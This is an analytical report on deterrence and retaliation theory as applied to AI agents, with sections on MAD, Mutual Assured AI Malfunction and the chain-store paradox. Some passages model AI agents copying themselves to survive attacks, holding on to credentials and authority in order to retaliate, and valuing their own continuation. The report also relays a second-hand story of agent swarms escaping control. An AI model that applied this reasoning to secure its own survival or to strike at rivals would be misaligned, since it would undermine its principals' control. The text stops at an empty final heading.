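# Deterrence and retaliation among AI agents with several holdings or several rivals

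## What makes a threat of retaliation work?

Deterrence means preventing an action by making its expected result worse for the actor than the result of holding back. A shopkeeper who prosecutes every thief practises it, and so does a state that promises to retaliate if invaded. Most of the theory comes from the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, and strategists did most of the original work between the late 1940s and the mid-1960s. Each side could do the other enormous harm, and neither could count on blocking it, so safety depended on what each side expected to happen after an attack.

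That theory usually concerns two states, both with a great deal to lose, and AI agents may fit it less well. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. It could be a language model with access to tools, a program trained to play a strategy game, or a more capable system that nobody has built yet. It normally acts for a principal, the person or organisation it works for. It may have many holdings, meaning separate things to defend, such as servers, accounts, a share of a market or provinces on a game board. It may also face many rivals, meaning other agents that could gain by attacking one of those holdings. The agent might lose nothing by retaliating, or its principal might lose something that the agent's calculations leave out.

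This report covers threats that AI agents make to one another. Researchers also study how AI affects deterrence between states, for instance whether better software for finding submarines would make a nuclear force easier to destroy, but in that work humans make the threats and other humans have to believe them. The boundary is a little blurred. The report includes a language model that plays a head of government in a simulated crisis, because the model picks the threats, but not a model that drafts options for a real general.

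### The vocabulary

A defender can make an attack unattractive by denial or by punishment. Denial, such as building a wall or patching a server, lowers the chance that the attack succeeds or the value of what it wins. Punishment leaves those unchanged and adds harm afterwards. Retaliation, which is harm done to an actual or supposed attacker in response to an attack, is a form of punishment. Strategists usually credit these terms to the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, who in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) tried to combine the two ideas in the title into a single theory.

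The American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, pointed out that forcible defence works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Hurting somebody, by contrast, gains nothing directly. It works only if the victim wants to avoid the harm, can see it coming, and can escape it by behaving differently. A lock can stop a crude program that tries every server on a list in turn, but a threat cannot, because punishment can deter only those AI agents whose choices depend on what they predict will follow.

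Deterrence also differs from compellence, the use of a threat to make another party do something or stop something it has already begun. Schelling introduced the word in the book's next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, and illustrated the difference with two cars. If I park across your path, I can sit still and leave you to decide whether to collide. To make me move, you have to drive at me so fast that you can't stop in time and only I can prevent the crash. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent threat needs a deadline and has to make clear how much compliance is enough. A demand to "go back", for example, leaves open how far. An agent that threatens an intruder already at work in its systems is therefore engaged mostly in compellence.

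The remaining terms come from nuclear planning. A first strike tries to destroy the opponent's weapons before they can be used, and a second strike is the reply with whatever survives. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued that only a second-strike capability deters. One outdated bomb from an obsolete aircraft might wreck many modern jets and missiles, he wrote, so a country's arsenal before an attack is a poor guide to what it could do afterward. He was disputing many of his contemporaries, who assumed that two nuclear powers would hold each other in check automatically, or that the West would be safe if it had as many bombers and missiles as the Soviets. When each side can retaliate with great harm even after the strongest attack the other can make, attacking first is ruinous for either. This situation is called mutual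 assured destruction (MAD). Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, coined the phrase in 1962 and meant the acronym as an insult.

### How likely must retaliation be?

A small numerical example makes the basic condition exact. A defending agent has several holdings, each worth 10 to it. A rival gains 6 by seizing one, and for now every attack is assumed to succeed. Retaliation takes 10 from the rival and 3 from the defender, but does not recover the holding. The defender is also assumed to be always able to retaliate, which Wohlstetter would not have granted. The units can be money, computing time, points in a game, or anything else the agents' choices tend to increase.

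Let *p* be the rival's estimate of the probability that the defender will retaliate. An attack then brings the rival, on average,

6 − 10*p*

and holding back brings it 0. The attack is a bad bet when 10*p* is greater than 6, that is, when *p* is above 0.6. A rival that puts the chance of retaliation at 50% expects to come out 1 ahead and attacks. At 70% it expects to lose 1 and leaves the holding alone. At exactly 60% it has no reason to prefer either. The threshold is always the attacker's gain divided by the harm that retaliation would do, so doubling the harm to 20 would halve the threshold to 30%, and harm of less than 6 would deter nobody even if it were certain.

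With *p* fixed, that arithmetic favors the biggest threat, but *p* tends to fall as the threat grows. Schelling gives the example of tanks sent to control a riot. A mildly electrified bumper threatens far less than crushing people or opening fire with machine guns, but it protects the vehicle better, because a crowd may not believe that the crews would do either merely to protect one another.

The rival's calculation does not include the defender's own loss of 3. Schelling calls this a paradox of deterrence: if the other side believes a threat, it need not matter much how badly carrying it out would hurt the one who makes it. Pedestrians, for example, stop trucks by stepping in front of them. Whether a threat works depends on its credibility, which is the degree to which the rival believes it would be carried out. (For an AI agent, "believes" need only mean the probability on which its choice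 depends.) A defender that would certainly retaliate is attacked if its rival puts the chance at 40%, while a bluffer is not attacked if its rival puts it at 80%. Schelling gives the example of a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who walks about London with explosives in his pocket and his hand on the detonator. The police leave him alone, and he says the explosives would not protect him if the police did not believe he would use them.

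Belief in the threat is only half of what the rival needs. Schelling insists that every threat carries an assurance with it: "one more step and I shoot" deters only if stopping means that no shot follows. The example shows how much this matters. Suppose the rival thinks that the defender may strike it anyway, with probability *r*, even if it behaves. Holding back now brings −10*r* instead of 0, and the condition for deterrence becomes

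*p* − *r* > 0.6

Suppose a defender retaliates against 90% of attacks but also strikes well-behaved rivals 40% of the time. A rival that expects a payoff of −3 from attacking and −4 from restraint will not be deterred. Deterrence depends on how much attacking raises the rival's chance of being struck, and a defender known for unprovoked strikes has reduced that difference.

Denial changes the same calculation by lowering the chance that an attack succeeds. If better defences cut that chance to one half, an attempt is worth 3 to the rival instead of 6, and a 30% chance of retaliation is enough to offset the gain. This holds only if the defender also punishes failed attempts. If it retaliates only after a loss, the defences halve both the expected punishment and the expected gain, and the threshold stays at 60%.

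### Would the defender really do it?

So far *p* has been a number in the rival's head. A careful rival will try to work it out from the defender's position, and that is where the threat gets into difficulty. The encounter has two steps. The rival attacks or holds back. If it attacks, the defender sees this and either retaliates or does nothing. Measured as changes from the starting point, the results are these:

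| Course of events | Rival | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Rival holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Rival attacks, defender does nothing | +6 | −10 |
| Rival attacks, defender retaliates | −4 | −13 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, working from the last decision to the first. The last decision is the defender's, just after the attack. It has lost the holding whatever it does next, and it ends at −10 if it does nothing and −13 if it retaliates. If it cares only about these numbers, it does nothing. The rival can make the same comparison, so it expects no retaliation and attacks, since attacking gives it +6 and not attacking gives it 0. The threatened retaliation was large enough to deter the rival if the rival had expected the defender to carry it out.

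In a single encounter between agents that calculate in this way, the value of the holding does not affect this result, because the defender loses the holding whether or not it retaliates. If the holding were worth 1,000, the defender would compare −1,000 with −1,003 and still do nothing. This differs from what people often assume, which is that an agent will retaliate more readily over something precious.

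The threat still looks sound in one sense, because it can be part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Suppose the rival plans to hold back and the defender plans to retaliate if attacked. The rival would lose 4 by attacking, so it has no reason to change its plan. The defender has no reason to change either, because it never has to retaliate and gets 0, its best possible result. These plans therefore form a Nash equilibrium, but so do "attack" and "do nothing", and the definition alone gives no ground for choosing between the two equilibria.

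In his *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, Karl-Göran Mäler explained that some Nash equilibria rest on empty threats, which the player would have no interest in carrying out if the moment came. The German economist Reinhard Selten, who shared the prize with Nash and John Harsanyi, addressed this problem by testing the players' plans at points that the game may never reach. His Nobel lecture dates this solution to a 1965 paper. A subgame starts from a single decision, with all earlier moves known, and includes everything that can follow. A set of plans is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including the whole game. The example has two subgames, the whole game and the defender's choice after an attack. "Retaliate if attacked" can be part of a Nash equilibrium in the first but not in the second, where retaliating gives the defender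 −13 and doing nothing gives −10. Only the combination of "attack" and "do nothing" is an equilibrium in both.

*Extensive-form games and subgame-perfect equilibrium*, an online tutorial, gives a market example of the same structure, in which an established firm threatens to fight any newcomer. The firm earns 2 if the newcomer stays out, 1 if it makes room for the newcomer and −1 if it fights. Once the newcomer has entered, the firm does better by making room than by fighting. The newcomer expects this and enters.

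Denial suffers less from this weakness because the defender acts while the holding can still be saved. Suppose the defender loses 3 by resisting an attack and saves the holding half the time. Resisting then gains it 5 on average, which is more than the 3 it loses, so the rival can be sure that it will resist. But the rival still attacks, because it expects to gain 3 by trying and loses nothing if it fails. With these numbers, the threat to resist is believable but too weak to deter the rival, while the threat to retaliate would be strong enough if the rival believed it.

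Schelling opens his chapter by observing that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, whereas some Frenchmen did doubt that the United States would launch missiles to defend France. He attributes the difference more to reflex than to calculation. People expect armies to defend their homeland even when the effort is futile, but they expect governments to hesitate before defending another country. It is far from obvious that an AI agent has such a reflex, or that its rivals would believe it had one. That would depend on its training and on what other agents could learn about it.

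If the rival knew that the defender would follow this calculation, *p* would be zero and the 60% threshold would not matter. *p* takes intermediate values because the rival seldom knows the defender's payoffs. Harsanyi won his share of the prize for his work on games like this, in which players lack complete information about one another's aims. Suppose the rival thinks that seven in ten defenders of the type it faces retaliate even when doing so leaves them worse off, but cannot tell which ones they are. Then *p* is 0.7, which is above the threshold, so the rival holds back even from a defender that would not have retaliated.

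The remaining solutions each change an assumption of the two-step game. The game ends after one attack, so no one can learn from the retaliation. A defender with more holdings to protect, or more rivals watching, may accept a loss of 3 now for the sake of its reputation. The game also lets the defender decide whether to retaliate after it has lost the holding. A commitment would change this by removing or penalising, in advance, the option of not carrying out the threat. Retaliation brings no direct gain in the game, but it might if it recovered the holding or disabled the attacker, and any gain above 3 would be enough to make the threat believable. Finally, the defender's loss from retaliating could be larger or smaller than 3. A state that answers a nuclear attack may bring a further attack on itself, so it could hardly lose more by retaliating. For a piece of software the loss may be close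 to zero, and at exactly zero the defender would have no reason either to retaliate or to hold back.

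## What would second-strike capability and mutual assured destruction mean for an AI agent?

The numerical example assumed that the defender could always retaliate. Without that assumption, *p* depends both on whether the defender would choose to retaliate and on whether it still could after the attack. An attacker may well target the AI agent itself, since a program that has been deleted or cut off from its network can't carry out a threat.

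Mutual assured destruction requires several things to be true at once:

- each side's means of retaliation would survive the strongest attack the other could make;
- the damage they could then do is more than the attacker would accept;
- the attacker has no defence that would cut the damage to a bearable level;
- the victim would know whom to strike;
- all of this holds in both directions, so that each side is exposed to the other.

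Nuclear states have met these conditions only roughly. An AI agent might survive an attack more easily than any missile force. But an agent that is nearly impossible to destroy may have nothing that a rival can threaten, and then only the rival is deterred.

### Ten bombers and ten hydrogen bombs

Wohlstetter disagreed with the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would make an attack foolish even for a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the lip of the bomb crater, Wohlstetter put the chance of one surviving at about one in a million. An editor who reprinted Wohlstetter's article from *Foreign Affairs* in 1959 summarized the argument as saying that deterrence depends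 on "what we would have left".

Survival is only one of six hurdles in Wohlstetter's account. A retaliatory force has to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime. Once the enemy attacks, it has to survive, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there and destroy targets that may be in shelters. If it has an independent 90% chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles, it has only a 59% chance of clearing them all. The rival in the example would then attack, because it holds back only when the chance of retaliation is above 60%. A design that helps with one hurdle can make another harder. Missile submarines are hard to find, for instance, but an enemy can jam the orders sent to them over long distances or destroy the centres that send those orders.

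An AI agent must meet a similar series of conditions to strike back. Some copy of it must survive the attack, that copy must still have the means to act, and the principal must be willing to let it act.

### Will a copy survive?

Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of destroying each copy of an agent, independently of the others. With ten copies, the chance of losing them all is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one survives is about 65%. With 50 copies, that chance rises to about 99.5%.

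Extra copies can protect a program much more cheaply than extra bombers could protect a bomber force. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that could destroy it, if it had no other protection, might cost sixteen million. Even after he allowed for unreliable and inaccurate missiles, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one, so he thought it unaffordable to rely on numbers alone for safety. Storing another copy of a program costs very little, and a surviving copy, unlike a surviving bomber, can make more copies if it finds machines to run on.

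However, the 99.5% depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Copies of a language model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, so an input that disables one copy will probably disable the rest. They may also share an operating system, a supplier or a password. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the attacker has found a flaw common to all the copies and can use it to destroy them all at once. The chance that at least one of 50 survives is then 0.7 × 0.995, or about 70%. Adding copies hardly raises this, because even with a million there would still be a 30% chance of losing them all.

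Using different models improves the odds that some copies survive more than adding copies of the same model does. If the agent's owner replaced half the copies with a different model, and each model had its own separate 30% chance of a fatal flaw, at least one of the 50 would survive with probability 88%. The United States divides its nuclear forces among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines for much the same reason. It is less clear whether the second model would carry out the first one's threats, since it might behave more like an ally than a copy.

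Placing copies of an agent far apart does little on its own to protect them. Wohlstetter argued that, to make an enemy use more bombs, American bases overseas only had to be far enough apart that one bomb could not destroy two of them, and that putting an ocean between them added very little. For software, the equivalent of the bomb's blast area is whatever the copies have in common. In this sense, two copies on different continents under the same cloud account are closer together than two on neighbouring machines with different owners.

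### Can the survivor act?

A copy of an agent on a disk does nothing until a machine runs it. To retaliate, it also needs a network connection, credentials (the passwords and keys that identify it to other systems) and delegated authority, such as permission to spend the principal's money or change firewall settings. These means of action are often concentrated in far fewer places than the copies. A rival could stop an agent with 50 copies from retaliating without touching any of them, by persuading a cloud provider to suspend its account or a bank to freeze its funds.

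The agent also can't be sure that its principal will support it. A company that discovers a break-in may take its systems offline while it investigates, and its own agent could be among the first things it switches off. Wohlstetter saw a similar problem with missiles that the United States and its allies would control jointly. The partners could disagree about ambiguous evidence, and each would weigh its own interests, so a decision to fire would take longer and might never come. He added that a missile is harder to authorise than a bomber because nobody can reliably call it back. A principal may likewise find it easier to approve reversible measures, such as blocking a rival's access, than to approve deleting the rival's data.

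Standing permission would shorten the delay, but it could also make a rival doubt that behaving well will keep it safe. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that autonomy can make a threat more credible but may ruin the assurance that has to accompany it, if people delegate decisions to AI agents in ways they can't easily undo. An adversary's uncertainty about whether people can undo the delegation may be enough. In the earlier condition, *p* − *r* > 0.6, delegation may raise both *p*, the chance of retaliation after an attack, and *r*, the chance of a strike on a rival that has behaved well.

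The chance of retaliation is the product of the chances that each of the three requirements is met. If a copy has a 99.5% chance of surviving, an 80% chance of keeping its means to act and a 70% chance that the principal lets it act, retaliation follows 56% of attacks, which is below the 60% threshold. With the common flaw, the figure drops to 39%. I made these percentages up, and in practice the three would influence one another, but they show why copying alone can't give an agent second-strike capability. Raising the principal's willingness from 70% to 80% would increase the 56% to 64% and deter the rival, while another thousand copies would add less than half a percentage point.

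Evaluators have found that existing models are increasingly able to perform the separate steps needed to run without human support. Continuing to run while a capable opponent tries to stop them would require more.

### Would the damage be unacceptable?

Wohlstetter distrusted the word "extinction", which his contemporaries used freely about nuclear war. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered well. He could imagine its leaders expecting to lose considerably fewer people than that if they struck first, and fearing something worse if they waited, such as defeat in a smaller war or a revolt spreading from the satellite states. So how much damage is enough to deter an attacker depends on what it expects to happen if it doesn't strike.

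Much of the damage one program can do to another is temporary. A company can restore an erased database from a backup, and an agent can resume work on a new server. If the rival in the example could undo 70% of the harm, it would lose 3 instead of 10, which is too little to deter it even if retaliation were certain. Software agents can also do lasting harm, for example by publishing secrets, wrecking machinery or draining an account beyond recovery.

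Defences also change faster in software. Wohlstetter calculated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000, that it would take about 60 if the people had good shelters, and that deep rock shelters could push the number above a thousand. Building such shelters takes years, but a software patch can close a hole within hours and stop any attack that relied on it. This makes the threat awkward to communicate, because an agent that reveals how it would break into a rival's systems has told the rival what to repair, whereas a state can parade a missile and still use it later. Lonergan similarly observes that the incentive for secrecy in military AI makes it hard to signal a capability by showing it.

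The victim also has to know whom to punish, and that is often harder among programs than among states with missiles.

### The agent with nothing to lose

Nuclear deterrence depends on a state being able to hide its submarines but not its cities. The submarines let it retaliate, and the exposed cities give it reason to fear retaliation. An AI agent's copies may be both its means of retaliation and, if it values its own continuation, what it stands to lose.

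Suppose an agent has 50 copies with no common flaw, and it counts losing all of them as a loss of 10 but losing only some as no loss. A rival that attacks every copy has about a 0.5% chance of destroying them all, so the agent's expected loss is only about 0.05. That is too small to deter it from seizing something worth 6 to it. The better the agent's second-strike capability, the less the rival can do to it, so destruction is no longer mutually assured, and the agent could deter others without being deterred itself.

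An agent that places no value on its own survival would be in that position with only one copy. Animals avoid death because evolution favoured those that did, but training may not give an AI system the same aversion. An agent might care about its own deletion only insofar as it helps or hinders its task. It might also want to survive only as long as the task lasts.

There is little evidence about existing agents. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the publication of the book with that title, relays interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's account of swarms of agents that broke loose at OpenAI during the summer of 2026, investigated their own mortality and took self-sacrificing action. I would not put much weight on this account, because it is second-hand and the post promotes a book about AI killing everyone. It is also ambiguous about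 deterrence, since an agent that investigates its own mortality may have something to fear, while one that sacrifices itself would hardly respond to a threat against a single copy.

Strategists have faced a milder form of this problem. Lonergan recalls that after the September 2001 attacks, many scholars asked whether terrorists or so-called rogue states could be deterred. She also repeats Schelling's point that whoever makes a threat must know what the adversary values. An agent indifferent to its own deletion may still value its goals, its resources or its principal.

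The most direct way to retaliate against an agent is to obstruct its goals. An agent whose purpose is to deliver goods on time can copy itself but not its trucks, so a rival could threaten to delay them. The rival has to know what the goal is, though, and Lonergan points out that even the engineers who build a generative model struggle to trace why it produced a particular decision. A rival that needs a day to retaliate also can't deter an agent that needs one more hour to finish its only task and cares about nothing afterwards.

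Threatening an agent's resources requires less knowledge of its goals, because computing power, money and access are useful for almost any goal. Lonergan suggests that states could threaten the energy supplies, data centres and advanced chips on which further progress in AI depends. An agent can't copy these the way it can copy itself. But a data centre usually serves many customers, so a strike on it would harm bystanders and might turn its owner into another opponent.

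The principal normally has a reputation, assets and legal duties, even when the agent has nothing of its own. The threat of harm to the principal could restrain an agent that counts the principal's losses as its own. Otherwise, the rival has to deter the principal and rely on it to restrain the agent. This is ordinary deterrence between organisations, except that the principal must also know what its agent is doing and be able to stop it in time. Lonergan adds that when the principal is a private firm, its interests may differ from those of its government, and a threat aimed at the government might not influence the firm.

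### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some writers think that states should deliberately preserve this kind of exposure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which major powers hold back from trying to build superintelligence because they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The name imitates MAD, but states, not the AI system, make and receive the threats. The AI system is the target, rather like a city in nuclear strategy.

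Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, reconstruct the argument in four steps. A state that reaches superintelligence first could dominate all the others. Its rival would rather risk war than accept that. The leading state would rather slow down than fight. So both settle for limited development. The threatened sabotage can begin with hacking and end with missiles. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions cyberattacks, the corruption of a rival's models and, at the extreme, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It describes a regime of mutual sabotage as a possible default and cites as precedents the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's.

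Wildeford and Delaney name seven features that, in their view, make MAD work, and they find that MAIM clearly lacks four of them:

- **A clear red line.** A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step obviously justifies an attack.
- **Visibility.** States could hide data centres or spread the computing over many sites.
- **Attribution.** An AI-enabled attack could imitate another country's methods.
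- **Shared understanding.** Governments do not yet think in terms of MAIM.

They call the other three doubtful. A state might lose its ability to retaliate, the sabotage might fail because the owner could rebuild or move the project, and an advanced AI system, unlike a warhead, might escape its owner's control. They also doubt that the threat is credible. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might rather risk American domination than sabotage an American project.

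Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that several of these objections apply the wrong test. MAIM depends on preemption, so a state sabotages a project because it sees an imminent danger, whether or not anyone has attacked it. MAIM therefore doesn't require a surviving retaliatory force, and the fear of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody could prove who was responsible. They propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its own successors. They say that under most projections, rivals would have months or years to react between that point and superintelligence. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. Nobody knows how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke an American nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit.

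I think the reply answers the objection about retaliation, but it also makes MAIM very different from MAD. Sabotage that stops a project is denial, and it works as punishment only if it leaves the victim worse off than giving up would have. Hendrycks and Khoja quote three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, who argued that a state loses its programme whether it halts the project itself or sabotage stops it. Suppose the project is worth 6 and sabotage stops it nine times in ten. An attempt is then worth 0.6 on average and giving up is worth 0, so the state has a reason to try.

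Hendrycks and Khoja answer that trying would be burdensome, because the state would have to protect its project and endure escalating interference. If protection reduced the payoff by 1, the attempt would be worth −0.4 and the state would do better to stop. But effective protection would also make sabotage less likely to succeed. If it cut the success rate of sabotage from 90% to 50%, the attempt would be worth 2. They add that the threat could steer even a state determined to continue away from the riskiest methods.

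Stability then depends on whether projects stay vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if they became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Stability also requires each side to see what the other is doing, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that MAIM would work despite poor visibility.

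A reply to Wildeford and Delaney's article, by someone who refers to the paper's authors as "we", concedes that limited visibility and unreliable sabotage make MAIM less stable than MAD. The writer thinks poor security and the small number of leading data centres keep these problems manageable for now. The reply adds that states that value the arrangement might later choose to concentrate their computing power in a few places, disclose how they use it and leave it without strong protection.

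Two of the three RAND critics have proposed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against whatever AI-enabled forces its adversaries develop. The rideout strategy is closer to Wohlstetter's advice because it concentrates on what would remain after an attack. It is also in tension with MAIM, which needs AI projects to remain vulnerable to attack. The nuclear powers could protect their missiles and leave their cities exposed, but an advanced AI project may be both a source of military strength and the thing a rival needs to threaten.

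Punishment could also come afterwards. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a public agreement that anyone who breaks a deal on AI should suffer more than they gained. This would add a loss that sabotage alone does not impose. But if the violator succeeded in building a superintelligence, it might be too strong for anyone to punish. Manheim answers in part that the agreement would include instructions for the superintelligence itself on how to remedy the violation, which assumes that the system would take the agreement into account.

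### Would advanced AI undo the nuclear second strike?

Much of the urgency in the case for MAIM comes from the fear that superintelligence could disable a nuclear arsenal. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do this. They define AGI as systems that are extremely capable of solving complex problems and achieving goals in the real world. They start from a prediction by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that superintelligent systems will locate an adversary's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. If he is right, the first country to build such systems could soon be the only nuclear power.

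Goldstein and Salib are unsure that he is. Nuclear weapons are old and fairly simple devices, and the first ones contained no computers. They are not on a network that an intruder could enter, although the systems that transmit launch orders may be more vulnerable. Submarines can stay hidden for long periods, and better sensors would not make engine noise carry any better through churning seawater. Lonergan cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may even help the hiding side, because it improves deception as well as detection. An AI agent has few of these advantages, since it normally needs a network to act and an attacker can use the same network to reach it.

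A state that believed its arsenal was in danger would try to protect it, and Goldstein and Salib find some of the likely measures alarming. It could give more people the authority to launch, so that an assassination would not prevent retaliation. It could build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically, perhaps unless someone regularly sends a coded message to stop it. A weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile in place and cause a nuclear winter, which missile defences could not prevent. Each of these measures makes retaliation after a real attack more certain, but also makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

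Even a secure arsenal deters only some attacks. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. Goldstein and Salib expect the same limit to apply if another country wins the race to AGI. The United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

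## Can an agent protect many holdings by retaliating over one?

Most people find it obvious that an agent can protect many holdings by retaliating over one, but Selten showed that the argument for this fails under the usual assumptions of game theory. Economists spent the next few years working out which assumption was responsible. The argument is that a defender with 20 holdings has a reason to retaliate that the defender in the two-step game, which lost 3 by retaliating and gained nothing, did not have. The rivals that want the other 19 holdings may be watching. If retaliating after the first attack saves even one later holding worth 10, the defender gains more than it lost, and a rival that works this out ought to take the threat seriously.

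### The chain-store paradox

Selten's example, in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), is a shop chain with a branch in each of 20 towns. Each town has one local competitor that might open a shop of its own. The competitors decide one after another, and each knows everything that has happened so far. When a competitor enters, the chain can either accept it or start a price war. The payoffs in each town are these:

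| Course of events | Competitor | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Competitor enters, chain accepts it | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

The chain wants the largest total over all 20 towns. We can work out what it will do by starting with the last town. If the 20th competitor enters, the chain has no later competitor to deter, so it accepts the entry and takes 2 rather than fighting and getting 0. The 20th competitor therefore enters. In the 19th town, a price war would be worthwhile only if it kept the 20th competitor out, but that competitor will enter regardless, so the chain accepts entry there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain's threats deter no one. It ends with 40, although it would have had 100 if every competitor had stayed out.

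Selten could find no mistake in this argument but did not believe that a sensible manager would act on it. Suppose the chain plans to fight in the first 17 towns and accept entry in the last three. If this deters all 17 competitors, the chain earns 91. Even if ten of them enter and suffer price wars before the rest decide to stay out, it earns 41. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, gives a similar calculation in which the chain fights seven price wars and then earns 45 because nine competitors stay out. That is more than 40 even before the last four towns are counted.

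Selten concluded that well-informed players would disobey the theory because people decide partly by routine and partly by imagining what might happen, and a formal proof does not always change their decision. If that were the whole explanation, a reputation for retaliating might work for people but fail for a program that can search every branch of the game.

### A small doubt is enough

Most economists now accept an explanation that doesn't depend on human limitations. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept Selten's sequence of encounters but made the rivals slightly unsure of the defender's payoffs. There is a small chance that the defender is tough, meaning it would rather fight than give in even with nobody watching. Because rivals can't tell which kind of defender they face, an ordinary one can fight early on and pass for tough.

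In their notation, a rival gets *b* if it attacks and the defender gives in, *b* − 1 if it attacks and the defender retaliates, and 0 if it holds back. In the running example, these payoffs are 6, −4 and 0. Dividing them by 10 gives *b* = 0.6, which is the threshold from the single encounter. Let *t* be the rival's belief that the defender is tough. With one holding left, an ordinary defender gives in, so the rival holds back only if *t* is above 0.6.

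With two holdings left, an ordinary defender may retaliate over one to save the other. Suppose *t* is below 0.6. If an ordinary defender always retaliated, the last rival would learn nothing from retaliation and would attack anyway. If it always gave in, retaliation would prove that a defender was tough, so an ordinary defender could save a holding worth 10 by retaliating at a loss of 3. It therefore retaliates just often enough that the last rival, after seeing it retaliate, believes there is exactly a 0.6 chance that it is tough. By Bayes' rule, that belief equals *t* divided by the total chance of retaliation, so the total chance is *t*/0.6. The rival facing two holdings holds back if that total is above 0.6, that is, if *t* is above 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36.

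Each additional holding multiplies the threshold by 0.6 again. The general rule is that with *n* holdings left, including the one at stake, a rival stays out when

*t* > *b*^*n*

The threshold shrinks quickly. With ten holdings left it is about 0.6%.

| Initial belief that the defender is tough | Holdings safe at the start, out of 20 | Out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 996 |
| 1% | 11 | 991 |
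| 0.1% | 7 | 987 |
| One in a million | 0 | 973 |

For a given belief, the same number of holdings is at risk however many the agent has (nine for a belief of 1%), and all the earlier ones are safe. An agent defending a thousand accounts therefore has much more reason to retaliate over one than an agent defending five.

Suppose the rivals start with a 10% belief that the defender is tough. The first 16 hold back, so the defender never has to act and the rivals learn nothing about it. The 17th attacks, because four holdings remain and 10% is below the 13% threshold for holding back at that point. An ordinary defender then retaliates about 40% of the time. If it gives in, everyone knows that it is ordinary, and the last three rivals attack too. If it retaliates, the belief that it is tough rises to 21.6%, which is exactly the next rival's threshold. That rival holds back 30% of the time, and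 a 30% chance of saving 10 just makes up for the 3 that the defender loses by retaliating. Further attacks that meet retaliation would raise the belief to 36% and then to 60%.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached much the same result by assuming a different kind of doubt. In their model, rivals suspect, with some small probability, that the defender follows a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing the market. Without that suspicion, they point out, past behaviour would not help predict what comes next, and a competitor that had watched a hundred price wars would still expect the defender to share the market. This version suits software rather well, because a program may well contain a fixed rule, and rivals have less reason to suspect a company's directors of following one.

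Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, had already suggested that players should treat one another's later moves as uncertain even when they know the payoffs. He assumes that players make a mistake more often when they lose less by it. In one of his examples, a player who would lose 1 by choosing wrongly at the last move does so 10% of the time. This makes the previous player's choice less clear-cut, and that player chooses wrongly 22% of the time. The uncertainty grows as the calculation moves back towards the start. In the chain-store game, this can keep most of the competitors out.

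### What the result depends on

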